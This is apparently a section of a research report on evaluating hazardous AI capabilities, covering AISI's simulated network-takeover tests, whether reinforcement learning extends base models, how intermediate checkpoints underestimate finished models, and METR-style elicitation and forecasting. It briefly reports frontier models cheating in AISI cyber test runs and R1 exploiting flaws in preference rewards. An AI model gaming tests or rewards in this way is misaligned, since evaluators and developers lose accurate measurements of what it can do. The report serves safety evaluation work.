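The most informative results on large budgets for a hazardous task come from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model has completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while a single attempt of 100 million sometimes succeeded.

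AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first completions, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the model, and its July study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Every run in the table had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Runs completed | Progress at the limit |
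|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 5 | Flat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 steps on average, still rising |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average, still rising |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Flat, at a high level |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 steps on average, stalled |

GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed 1 of 10, and that the two most reliable models completed 6 and 7.

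With so few runs, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could easily be due to chance. Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, provides better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is stronger. The first checkpoint never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. Some completions may also need to be discounted, since The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent across AISI's cyber test runs.

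If a model's score is still rising at 100 million tokens, it is only a lower bound on what that model can do with that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if its slope near the limit was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, three of the five models they examined were still improving. In May, AISI had expected recent models in particular to improve beyond 100 million tokens. The flat curve for the newer Mythos Preview does not fit that expectation well, but it comes from only five runs and was already near the top of the scale, where little improvement was possible.

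A flat curve has more than one possible cause. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long operation going. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Some runs of the newer Mythos Preview may have gone wrong early, in which case a fresh start would help more than extra tokens. If its true completion rate is 60 per cent, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 94 per cent of the time.

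Repeated runs are also cheap compared with the budgets in many threat models. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. At the higher price, a million dollars would pay for more than 11,000 runs. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, even it would have about a 65 per cent chance of completing the attack at least once in ten runs. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these figures apply to an attacker who can practise on a copy or chooses a badly defended target.

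### Can many attempts on an early model predict its later skill?

Whether heavy sampling of an early checkpoint can reveal the later ceiling depends on whether reinforcement learning does more than make occasional successes reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning doesn't extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

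The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly everything the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training had made good solutions more frequent but some rare ones even rarer. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

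Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Wen and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained model kept its lead on AIME problems under this stricter test, even at large numbers of attempts, although that result depends on how reliable the judging model was.

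*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, tested a different objection, that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. On some tasks, including a type of puzzle not in the training set, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model did well.

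The Nvidia results also partly support Yue and colleagues. On some mathematics tests where the original model was already strong, long training left the score when many attempts were allowed unchanged or lower. Training extended the model's abilities most where the original had been weak. The starting models also differed, since Nvidia's had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and most of those used by Yue and colleagues had not.

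These findings fit the controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning helped models solve problems just beyond what they could reliably do. The claim that base models always contain the later ability is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that if an early checkpoint solves a task even occasionally, later training will probably make the model more reliable at it, at least when developers train on similar tasks and can grade the answers automatically. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly small models and harmless problems, so it is uncertain how well it applies to long, hazardous tasks.

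Heavy sampling is still worthwhile for an evaluator. If an early Larch checkpoint solves a task twice in 256 attempts, a test with five attempts would record no successes about 96 per cent of the time. But even 256 failures would not rule out a later gain, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, which can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

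## When does testing an intermediate checkpoint underestimate the finished model?

A checkpoint may fail a test only because it hasn't yet had the training it needs to pass. In 2024, METR measured how much such training can matter by running successive versions of GPT-4, from the base model to the version OpenAI released in June 2023, in the same simple scaffold.

METR used 195 tasks from 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering hard science questions with a browser. The tasks were mostly harmless, and METR chose ones it expected to show differences between the agents of the time. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task. That is at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and scores had stopped rising by that point, so the token limit doesn't explain the results.

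The GPT-4 base model scored 5 per cent (plus or minus 2), and the June release scored 30 per cent (plus or minus 6). An evaluator who had tested GPT-4 straight after pretraining would have measured a sixth of the score it reached after OpenAI's later training. The gain from that training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

METR then kept the June version and improved the agent around it, adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of the agent's actions, so that the agent could propose eight actions at each step and take the one the reward model scored highest. The score rose to 38 per cent (plus or minus 6), but this further gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about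 16 points.

The first gap may be too large. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and more work would probably have raised the 5 per cent. METR also screened some task families with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and kept only those where the agent succeeded at least once. METR thought this selection might exaggerate the differences between agents.

The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR left many obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which didn't offer reinforcement learning. METR also thought hazardous tasks might leave more room for easy improvement than its own tasks did, since hazardous tasks are probably less like the work OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do.

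### What each stage added to DeepSeek-R1

Few developers publish scores from partway through a training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1, and its figures are more detailed than METR's.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Such a reward supplies few new facts, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of what the model had learned in pretraining. Some may have come from learning the format, since the base model had no worked examples to follow.

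At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and the model's performance jumped. A test at step 8,000, more than three quarters of the way through training, would have missed this jump.

DeepSeek then built R1, using R1-Zero's reasoning as training material, and saved three checkpoints. It trained Dev1 on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to produce Dev2. For Dev3, DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out, this fine-tuning started again from the base model, so Dev3 used training material from the earlier checkpoints but not their weights. A last round of reinforcement learning, which included safety training, produced R1.

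| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions that need more reasoning) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
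| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.4 points across all five checkpoints, while Aider-Polyglot scores more than quadrupled from R1-Zero to R1. The table starts with R1-Zero, so it leaves out the even larger rise in mathematics scores from the base model.

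The SimpleQA score also ended where it began, but it fell to 17.8 per cent at Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised it by 10 points. That training is unlikely to have taught the model so many obscure facts, so even a factual quiz probably underestimated what Dev1 knew.

The software repair score rose only 6 points from R1-Zero to R1, much less than the Aider-Polyglot score. DeepSeek attributes this to doing little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each solution took too long. Scores on a practical test rise quickly only if the developer trains the model on something close to what the test measures.

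Earlier checkpoints sometimes outperformed later ones. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond and scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1's 78.8. An evaluator with only Dev1 would have underestimated R1's AIME score by 21 points, even though the earlier R1-Zero had nearly matched that score. If an adversary could obtain any of these models, the ceiling for each task would be at least the highest score any of them achieved on it.

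Two versions of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, show a similar contrast between knowledge and reasoning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers* reports that AIME scores rose from 42 per cent for o1-preview to 79.2 for the version of 17 December 2024. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* gives 42.4 and 42.6 per cent for the same two versions. However, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists 47 per cent for the version released on 5 December, which makes the knowledge result slightly less clear.

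### When the underestimate is large

The gap between a checkpoint and the finished model tends to be large when the checkpoint already has the knowledge and later training supplies the skill (a high k and a low r in the earlier formula). The Aider-Polyglot score rose by 19 points between Dev2 and Dev3, and DeepSeek credits the programming examples and general text it added then. For hazardous work, the most misleading checkpoint answers questions about the field well, fails nearly every practical task, and has not yet been trained on long tasks.

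Some checkpoints also fail because the prompt format doesn't suit them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that base models tend to be unstable when asked a question directly, so it includes three worked examples in their prompts. Yet DeepSeek found that worked examples consistently lowered the finished R1's performance. An evaluator who uses the same prompt at every stage is therefore likely to underestimate at least one checkpoint.

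Testing an intermediate checkpoint can also underestimate the finished model if the checkpoint tends to repeat itself. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning taught a family of Arabic-centred models to hold a conversation but left them prone to endless repetition, which the developers needed a separate round of training to correct. A model with this problem may fail a task it could otherwise do because it uses up its token budget repeating itself.

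Formatting errors can even reduce a score to zero. In one test in OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025), the model had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, and it failed every time. OpenAI suspected poor instruction-following, because the model kept calling a tool that didn't exist despite repeated correction.

Small faults of this kind lower a score most when it counts only complete success. Suppose an early checkpoint of Larch could otherwise complete a computer task that takes 30 tool calls, but formats only 95 per cent of its calls correctly. If the scaffold ends the run at the first faulty call, Larch completes the task 21 per cent of the time. Formatting 99.5 per cent of calls correctly would raise its success rate to 86 per cent, even if it had learned nothing new about computers. A score that gave credit for each correct call would rise by only 4.5 points.

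The problem is worse if the developer leaves tool-use training until late. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models with separate versions for long reasoning and for following ordinary instructions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the instruction version starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint of the reasoning version and is then trained on about 2.2 million more examples, some of which show how to call functions. An agentic test of the shared checkpoint would take place before the model trained on those examples.

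Even a released model's score can underestimate what its developer could soon produce from the same base. The finished R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because the necessary training would be easy to set up.

### When the underestimate is small

The gap should be smaller if the checkpoint has already had broad training in reasoning and tool use. METR's modest 8-point gain from its own improvements partly supports this. But METR had neither OpenAI's resources nor access to the model's weights, so the gain doesn't show how much another round of training by OpenAI would have added.

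*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers gave a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning 20 steps of reinforcement learning across 14 training environments. Its first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified went from 61.2 to 60.4 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its score with eight attempts fell from 46.1 to 39.3 per cent, a difference of only six tasks. The researchers ran the training once and treat the result as preliminary. R1-Zero had about 500 times as many steps, so the result mainly shows that a very short stage of reinforcement learning may change little.

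How much a checkpoint underestimates the finished model also depends on what the remaining training is for. R1's last round of reinforcement learning aimed largely at making answers more helpful and harmless, and it raised the AIME score by less than 2 points. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek describes the improvement in programming and mathematics as marginal, yet the score on Aider-Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose by 8.5 points. An evaluator who knew only that the remaining training was about user preferences would not have expected that programming gain.

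Later training may also add less when nobody can easily check the results. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, because the model tended to exploit flaws in such rewards when it trained on them for longer. Success in much hazardous work is similarly hard to grade automatically. But skills can transfer from harmless tasks, as they did from string puzzles to arithmetic in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so poor rewards in the hazardous field don't guarantee a small gap between the checkpoint and the finished model.

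Even a late checkpoint can underestimate the finished model. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes completed the Cooling Tower attack, which the first version had always failed.

Comparing early checkpoints doesn't reliably show which will end up strongest. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), researchers gave a model six different kinds of mid-training, then applied thousands of reinforcement learning updates to each version. They waited until the end to choose a version because a high score right after mid-training did not by itself identify the best starting point. An evaluator who followed up only the highest-scoring checkpoint could miss the one that would improve most with further training.

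### The dispute over OpenAI's o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. The company had run its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, and other tests, including those for refusals, on the release version. OpenAI described the release version as having the same base model, with incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the results from the earlier checkpoint still applied.

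Some of those results looked odd. The near-final checkpoint often did worse than o1-preview, an earlier and supposedly weaker model.

| Test | o1-preview | o1, near-final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level, 12 attempts | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level, 12 attempts | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level, 12 attempts | 16% | 13% |
| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal, 10 attempts | 37% | 24% |
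| SWE-bench Verified, first attempt | 41.3% | 40.9% |

OpenAI attributed the difference on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI improved that skill, among others, in o1 before release, so its explanation gave a reason to expect the released model to score higher.

The blogger Zvi brought the problem to wider attention in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon and conceded that the company had run some benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon said that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He added that such evaluations exist to certify that a model is not dangerous and don't need to show its best performance.

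Zvi thought this made matters worse, because a developer needs an upper limit on what a model can do to certify that it is safe, and tests of a weaker checkpoint can only give a lower limit. He also objected that the card did not cover o1 pro, a stronger version launched at the same time. He sent OpenAI his questions on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

Zvi's criticism went too far in treating the refusal tests as if they too came from the older checkpoint, when OpenAI had run them on the release version. He also assumed that METR had probably tested the final o1, but METR had received an even earlier checkpoint. The online card names both checkpoints and the tests run on each, although it labels the near-final one "o1" in the dangerous capability results.

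OpenAI's later results weaken the case that the difference was unlikely to matter, at least for programming. OpenAI could argue this because it had rated both o1-preview and the near-final o1 as low risk in cybersecurity, so better instruction-following might only have brought o1 back up to o1-preview's level. But the *o3 mini system card* lists o1 at 48 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and VentureBeat reports 48.9 per cent for the 17 December version. Both scores are clearly above o1-preview's, which the near-final checkpoint had only matched.

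Part of the rise could come from OpenAI later using only 477 of the original 500 tasks. If the checkpoint had failed all 23 of the dropped tasks, its score on the rest would have been about 43 per cent instead of 40.9. The other 5 or more points of the rise could come from the newer model or from other changes in how OpenAI ran the test.

The figures don't show how much the released o1 had gained in hacking, because OpenAI reused the hacking scores from its earlier cards in the o3-mini card instead of testing o1 again. The dispute therefore ended with good evidence that the tested checkpoint was weaker at programming, but no direct measurement of the gap in hacking, the hazardous skill the tests were meant to assess.

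METR's results give another reason to doubt that the early scores were close to a ceiling. The checkpoint it tested, using a scaffold METR had adapted to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR judged that about 70 per cent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. It didn't know which tool format OpenAI had used in training, so the checkpoint and the scaffold may both have lowered the score.

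The scaffold mattered even more for o3-mini. With the same scaffold as o1, the launch candidate scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 9 points below o1. With OpenAI's internal tools, a slightly different, non-final checkpoint scored 61 per cent, and OpenAI cited o3-mini's SWE-bench performance in raising the autonomy rating from low to medium. o1 might not have gained as much, since it didn't support tools for running code and editing files. But o1's low rating rested on a test without the tools that had raised o3-mini's score.

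OpenAI had also tested a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview, so the o1 case was not a one-off mistake. Wallace and colleagues later did the same with gpt-oss. Roon's explanation was that fast progress forced OpenAI to write system cards more often. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a response to the dispute, argues that companies will cut corners on burdensome tests as long as testing is voluntary.

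### Safety training can lower scores

Training that follows an intermediate test can lower a model's score. OpenAI tested o3-mini on a browser task that required placing an order with a laboratory supplier. The version without safety training succeeded 92 per cent of the time, and the version with it never succeeded. Both versions succeeded 92 per cent of the time on another browser task, looking up a record in a public database. The safety training had evidently not damaged the model's ability to browse, so the score probably dropped because the model refused to place the order.

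Such a refusal hardly lowers the ceiling for an adversary who has the weights, but training can also reduce a model's real performance. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's scores.

A model can perform better after safety training than before it. In one of OpenAI's browser tests with a simpler scaffold, o1-preview found the database record in all ten runs after safety training and in none of the ten before it, a difference that is hard to put down to chance. An evaluator who tested only the version without safety training would have concluded that o1-preview could not do the task. The safety-trained o3-mini also did better at finding errors in laboratory protocols, scoring 23 per cent compared with 18. OpenAI notes that its models without safety training go through different post-training from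 the ones it launches, so they may also have missed some useful practice.

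## How can an evaluator allow for training stages that have not been run?

A developer may have to decide how heavily to guard a model before it has finished training it, so the evaluator needs to estimate a score that nobody can measure yet. The evaluator can run a short version of the missing training, or assume that the training will add about as much as it added to an earlier model. The evaluator can also measure knowledge and skill separately and calculate what they would achieve together, or use a score that starts to rise before the model can complete a whole task.

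### Running a short version of the later training

An evaluator can copy the checkpoint, give the copy a small amount of the planned training, and test it. This requires access to the weights and a working training system, so usually only the developer can do it.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that a little training on a task can reveal an ability before it would otherwise appear. The researchers evaluated saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four tests covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. When prompted with a few examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did little better than chance on all four. The larger models did clearly better by the end of their training, and the researchers tried to predict from the small model alone when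 that improvement would begin.

They fine-tuned the small checkpoints on varying amounts of data from each task. The more data they used, the earlier in pretraining the scores began to rise. They described the pattern with this formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and falls as pretraining continues. The score stays at a floor, B, until L drops below E, and then climbs at a rate set by A. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve for how E changes with the amount of fine-tuning data. They then extrapolated it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would start to improve.

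The predictions were accurate on all four tests. To see how far ahead they could predict, the researchers withheld the later checkpoints. For general knowledge and school mathematics, they could still predict the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it (4.3 and 3.9 times ahead), but for grammar and common sense they needed models trained with about half (2.3 and 1.9 times ahead). They also predicted that LLaMA 2 would start solving a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

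These forecasts covered further pretraining, not later post-training. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, which most composed capabilities require.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) came closer to the evaluator's problem by applying reinforcement learning to unfinished models. They saved checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 per cent. However, that figure comes from successful runs, and some repeats on early checkpoints produced no improvement. An evaluator who runs the training once and sees no gain therefore has only weak evidence that no gain is possible.

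Bansal and colleagues trained until scores stopped rising, which an evaluator may not be able to afford. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes fitting an S-shaped curve to a shorter run and using it to predict the score later in training. It reports accurate predictions, including for a model with 8 billion parameters whose full run took 100,000 chip-hours, or about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

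It is hard to tell from a short training run where scores will level off. Suppose a run raises a score from 10 to 20 per cent while training compute grows tenfold. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 25 per cent fits both points exactly, and so does one with a ceiling of 80. After another hundredfold increase in compute, the first curve reaches 25 per cent and the second 52. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs did not reliably reveal the ceiling unless they were long enough to approach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reliability of such forecasts also depends on the training data and the subject of the test.

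Stopping after supervised fine-tuning saves money but can be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that models with high scores after fine-tuning often did not do best after reinforcement learning. Success over many attempts and loss on unseen reasoning examples were better predictors. The experiments used more than a million chip-hours, but all were on mathematics.

An evaluator who can't train the model at all can give the checkpoint a strong scaffold instead. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments could become a way to forecast future capabilities that takes few resources. Developers have often trained models to do things that used to require a scaffold, which supports the idea. But a checkpoint may be too weak to use the scaffold, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to use Naptime's tools.

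### Carrying over the gain from an earlier model

A developer that kept its previous model's checkpoints can test them to measure how much each training stage added, then use those gains to estimate what the remaining stages would add to the new model. This needs no new training, but outside evaluators rarely have the old checkpoints.

METR measured the rise from 5 to 30 per cent between the GPT-4 base model and the June 2023 release partly so that evaluators could make rough adjustments of this kind. But evaluators can apply that gain to a new model in several ways, and data from one earlier model isn't enough to tell which is right. If a new base model scores 10 per cent, adding the same 25 points gives 35 per cent, multiplying the score by six gives 60 per cent, and increasing the odds of success by the same factor as for GPT-4 gives about 48 per cent.

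The gain may also grow with the amount of pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on records of chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games in pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. A gain measured on a predecessor with less pretraining would therefore tend to be too small.

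The final score was easier to predict than the rate of improvement. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after reinforcement learning had an absolute value between 0.93 and 0.99, and was strongest for the longest training. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. A developer could therefore use the relationship between pretraining loss and final score in its earlier models to predict a new model's score. This should work only if post-training stays much the same.

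*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 reinforcement learning and related training runs on two base models, using competition mathematics problems that the base models rarely solved. Runs on the same base model largely improved performance on the same problems, even though different groups had carried them out with different methods. The correlation between the two base models in which problems improved was only 0.25.

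An older version built on the same base model is therefore a much better guide than one built on a different base. For 17 of the 18 runs, the gains of one existing checkpoint predicted the new run's gains better than the combined measurements Duan made before training. A developer that repeats post-training on the same base can use this result directly. With a new base, even a correct forecast of the average gain could miss which tasks the model will learn, and a single hazardous task may matter more than the average.

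### Measuring knowledge and skill separately

When there is no suitable earlier model, the evaluator can return to the formula (k × r)^m. Experts write a correct solution and divide it into m steps. The evaluator measures k by asking the model short questions about the necessary facts. To measure r, the evaluator sets up the situation at each step, supplies the facts, and checks whether the model uses them correctly. The evaluator then replaces today's r with the value expected after training and recalculates the result. This takes expert time but little computing power.

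The formula leaves out the separate skill of combining steps. In Qu's experiments, three small models performed two operations on strings of digits almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined the two operations, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero and raised the third, which had occasionally solved problems in the training set, to 48 per cent.

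Separate tests can also miss a skill. Some of Qu's models learned one of the operations only from worked examples that combined both. They could use it within a full solution but almost always failed when asked to do it alone. An evaluator who relied on the separate test would have set r near zero for that step.

### From an estimate to a safety margin

Suppose that a five-step task gives k = 0.9 and r = 0.5, so the checkpoint should complete it 1.8 per cent of the time. The developer plans more reinforcement learning, and results from its earlier models suggest that this will raise r to between 0.8 and 0.95. The finished model's expected score is then:

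- at the low end, (0.9 × 0.8)^5 = 19 per cent
- at the high end, (0.9 × 0.95)^5 = 46 per cent.

METR's example protocol adjusts a measured score for expected gains and then compares the result with the threshold. If the policy requires stronger safeguards at 50 per cent, a cautious evaluator would use the high estimate of 46 per cent. The safety margin would be 44 points, the difference between that estimate and the measured score of 1.8 per cent. The checkpoint's measured score is 48 points below the threshold, so it would pass by 4 points.

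That result is fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the high estimate.

| Change | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Training raises r only to 0.8 | 19% |
| The model notices half its mistakes and gets one more try at the step | 52% |
| A scaffold reliably does one of the five steps | 53% |
| The missing facts all belong to the same tasks | 70% |
| A search tool supplies every missing fact (k = 1) | 77% |

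The assumption about k makes the largest difference, although the training was expected to change only r. Even without a search tool, k is hard to measure precisely enough. If the model answers 180 of 200 factual questions correctly, its true k could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.94. That range alone puts the high estimate anywhere from 36 to 57 per cent. Under METR's protocol, an evaluator whose uncertainty includes the threshold should test more or treat the model as above it. The evaluator would need a larger set of questions and a test with a search tool before relying on the 4 points.

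The estimate could also be far too high. If the model can't combine the steps, as with two of Qu's models, its score could stay at zero however good r becomes. But an evaluator shouldn't lower the estimate for this reason without testing it, because a modest number of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to succeed in the same models.

### Scoring partial progress

A whole-task score near zero is a poor basis for forecasting, so the evaluator can give partial credit instead.

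Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. With k = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the model should finish 20 per cent of the time with two steps left and 45 per cent with one left. In 50 runs of each kind, that is about 10 and 22 successes, compared with about one on the whole task. If the model does well from the halfway point but never reaches it unaided, its weakness lies in the early steps or in choosing what to do next.

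METR's protocol instead combines results from tasks of different lengths. It sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks that take people about four times as long as those in the level below. METR adds up the average success rates for all the levels to get a score, L, and converts it into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. A model that succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the tasks in the first five levels, and on none above that, has a horizon of 1.7 hours. If its success on the fifth level, which has day-long tasks, rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the horizon grows to 2.3 hours, even though the model still fails every longer task. METR had not confirmed that the score rises smoothly with training compute.

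Some gains look sudden even when measured on a finer scale. On two of their tests, Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, instead of only counting right and wrong answers. The probability still improved little until a certain point, then rose.

Partial progress is also an unreliable guide to which tasks a model will learn next. Duan measured the probability each base model assigned to correct solutions written by a larger model, and how often it solved each problem itself. The best measurement or combination of measurements accounted for only 24 to 30 per cent of the predictable variation in gains, but 54 to 58 per cent of the predictable variation in final accuracy. An evaluator can therefore forecast a model's final accuracy more easily than how much it will improve.

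A score that gives credit for each completed step can hide one essential step that the model can't do. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average in AISI's simulated network attack but never finished it. The average doesn't show why, so the evaluator has to read the runs.

### Sorting the failures

METR's elicitation guidelines turn that reading into a procedure for estimating what a moderate amount of further work would achieve, without having to do all of it. Evaluators first give the model good tools and at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working on long tasks. They then sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

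- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are refusals, software bugs, and waiting for a person to confirm something when nobody is there.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea or forgetting the goal.
- Trade-offs are easy to fix on one task, but the fix could cause trouble on others. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

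A model's failure counts as spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. The failure should also recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a fixable habit, but one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates probably has poor judgement.

The evaluators first work on a development set, separate from the tasks used for the final score. They fix or patch every spurious failure and try to train away the others. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then run the test set. If a spurious failure appears, they can fix it and run the task again, correct it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Evaluators can treat a trade-off as spurious,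 or try to fix it on the development set and accept whatever failures remain.

Suppose Larch tries and fails to recover a deleted file from a copy of a disk. The record of the run shows three problems. Larch stopped to ask for permission to continue, then used most of its tokens reading irrelevant logs in full, and finally misread the disk's format and concluded that the file was gone.

The request for permission is spurious, so the evaluator tells Larch to proceed and resumes the run from that point. Reading the logs in full is a trade-off, because the habit might help on another task. The evaluator had already added a reminder of the remaining tokens to the scaffold, because one had mostly solved this problem on the development set. The reminder didn't work this time, and the evaluator makes no further correction. Misreading the format is a real failure that training on practice tasks had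 not fixed, so the run counts as a failure. If asking for permission had been the only problem, the evaluator could have counted the run as a success.

In the final report, evaluators explain why each unsuccessful run failed. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that the safety margin is large enough. A third party can check the explanations against the records. METR suggests testing the declarations later, by asking another team to improve the score or comparing the forecast with the model's eventual performance.

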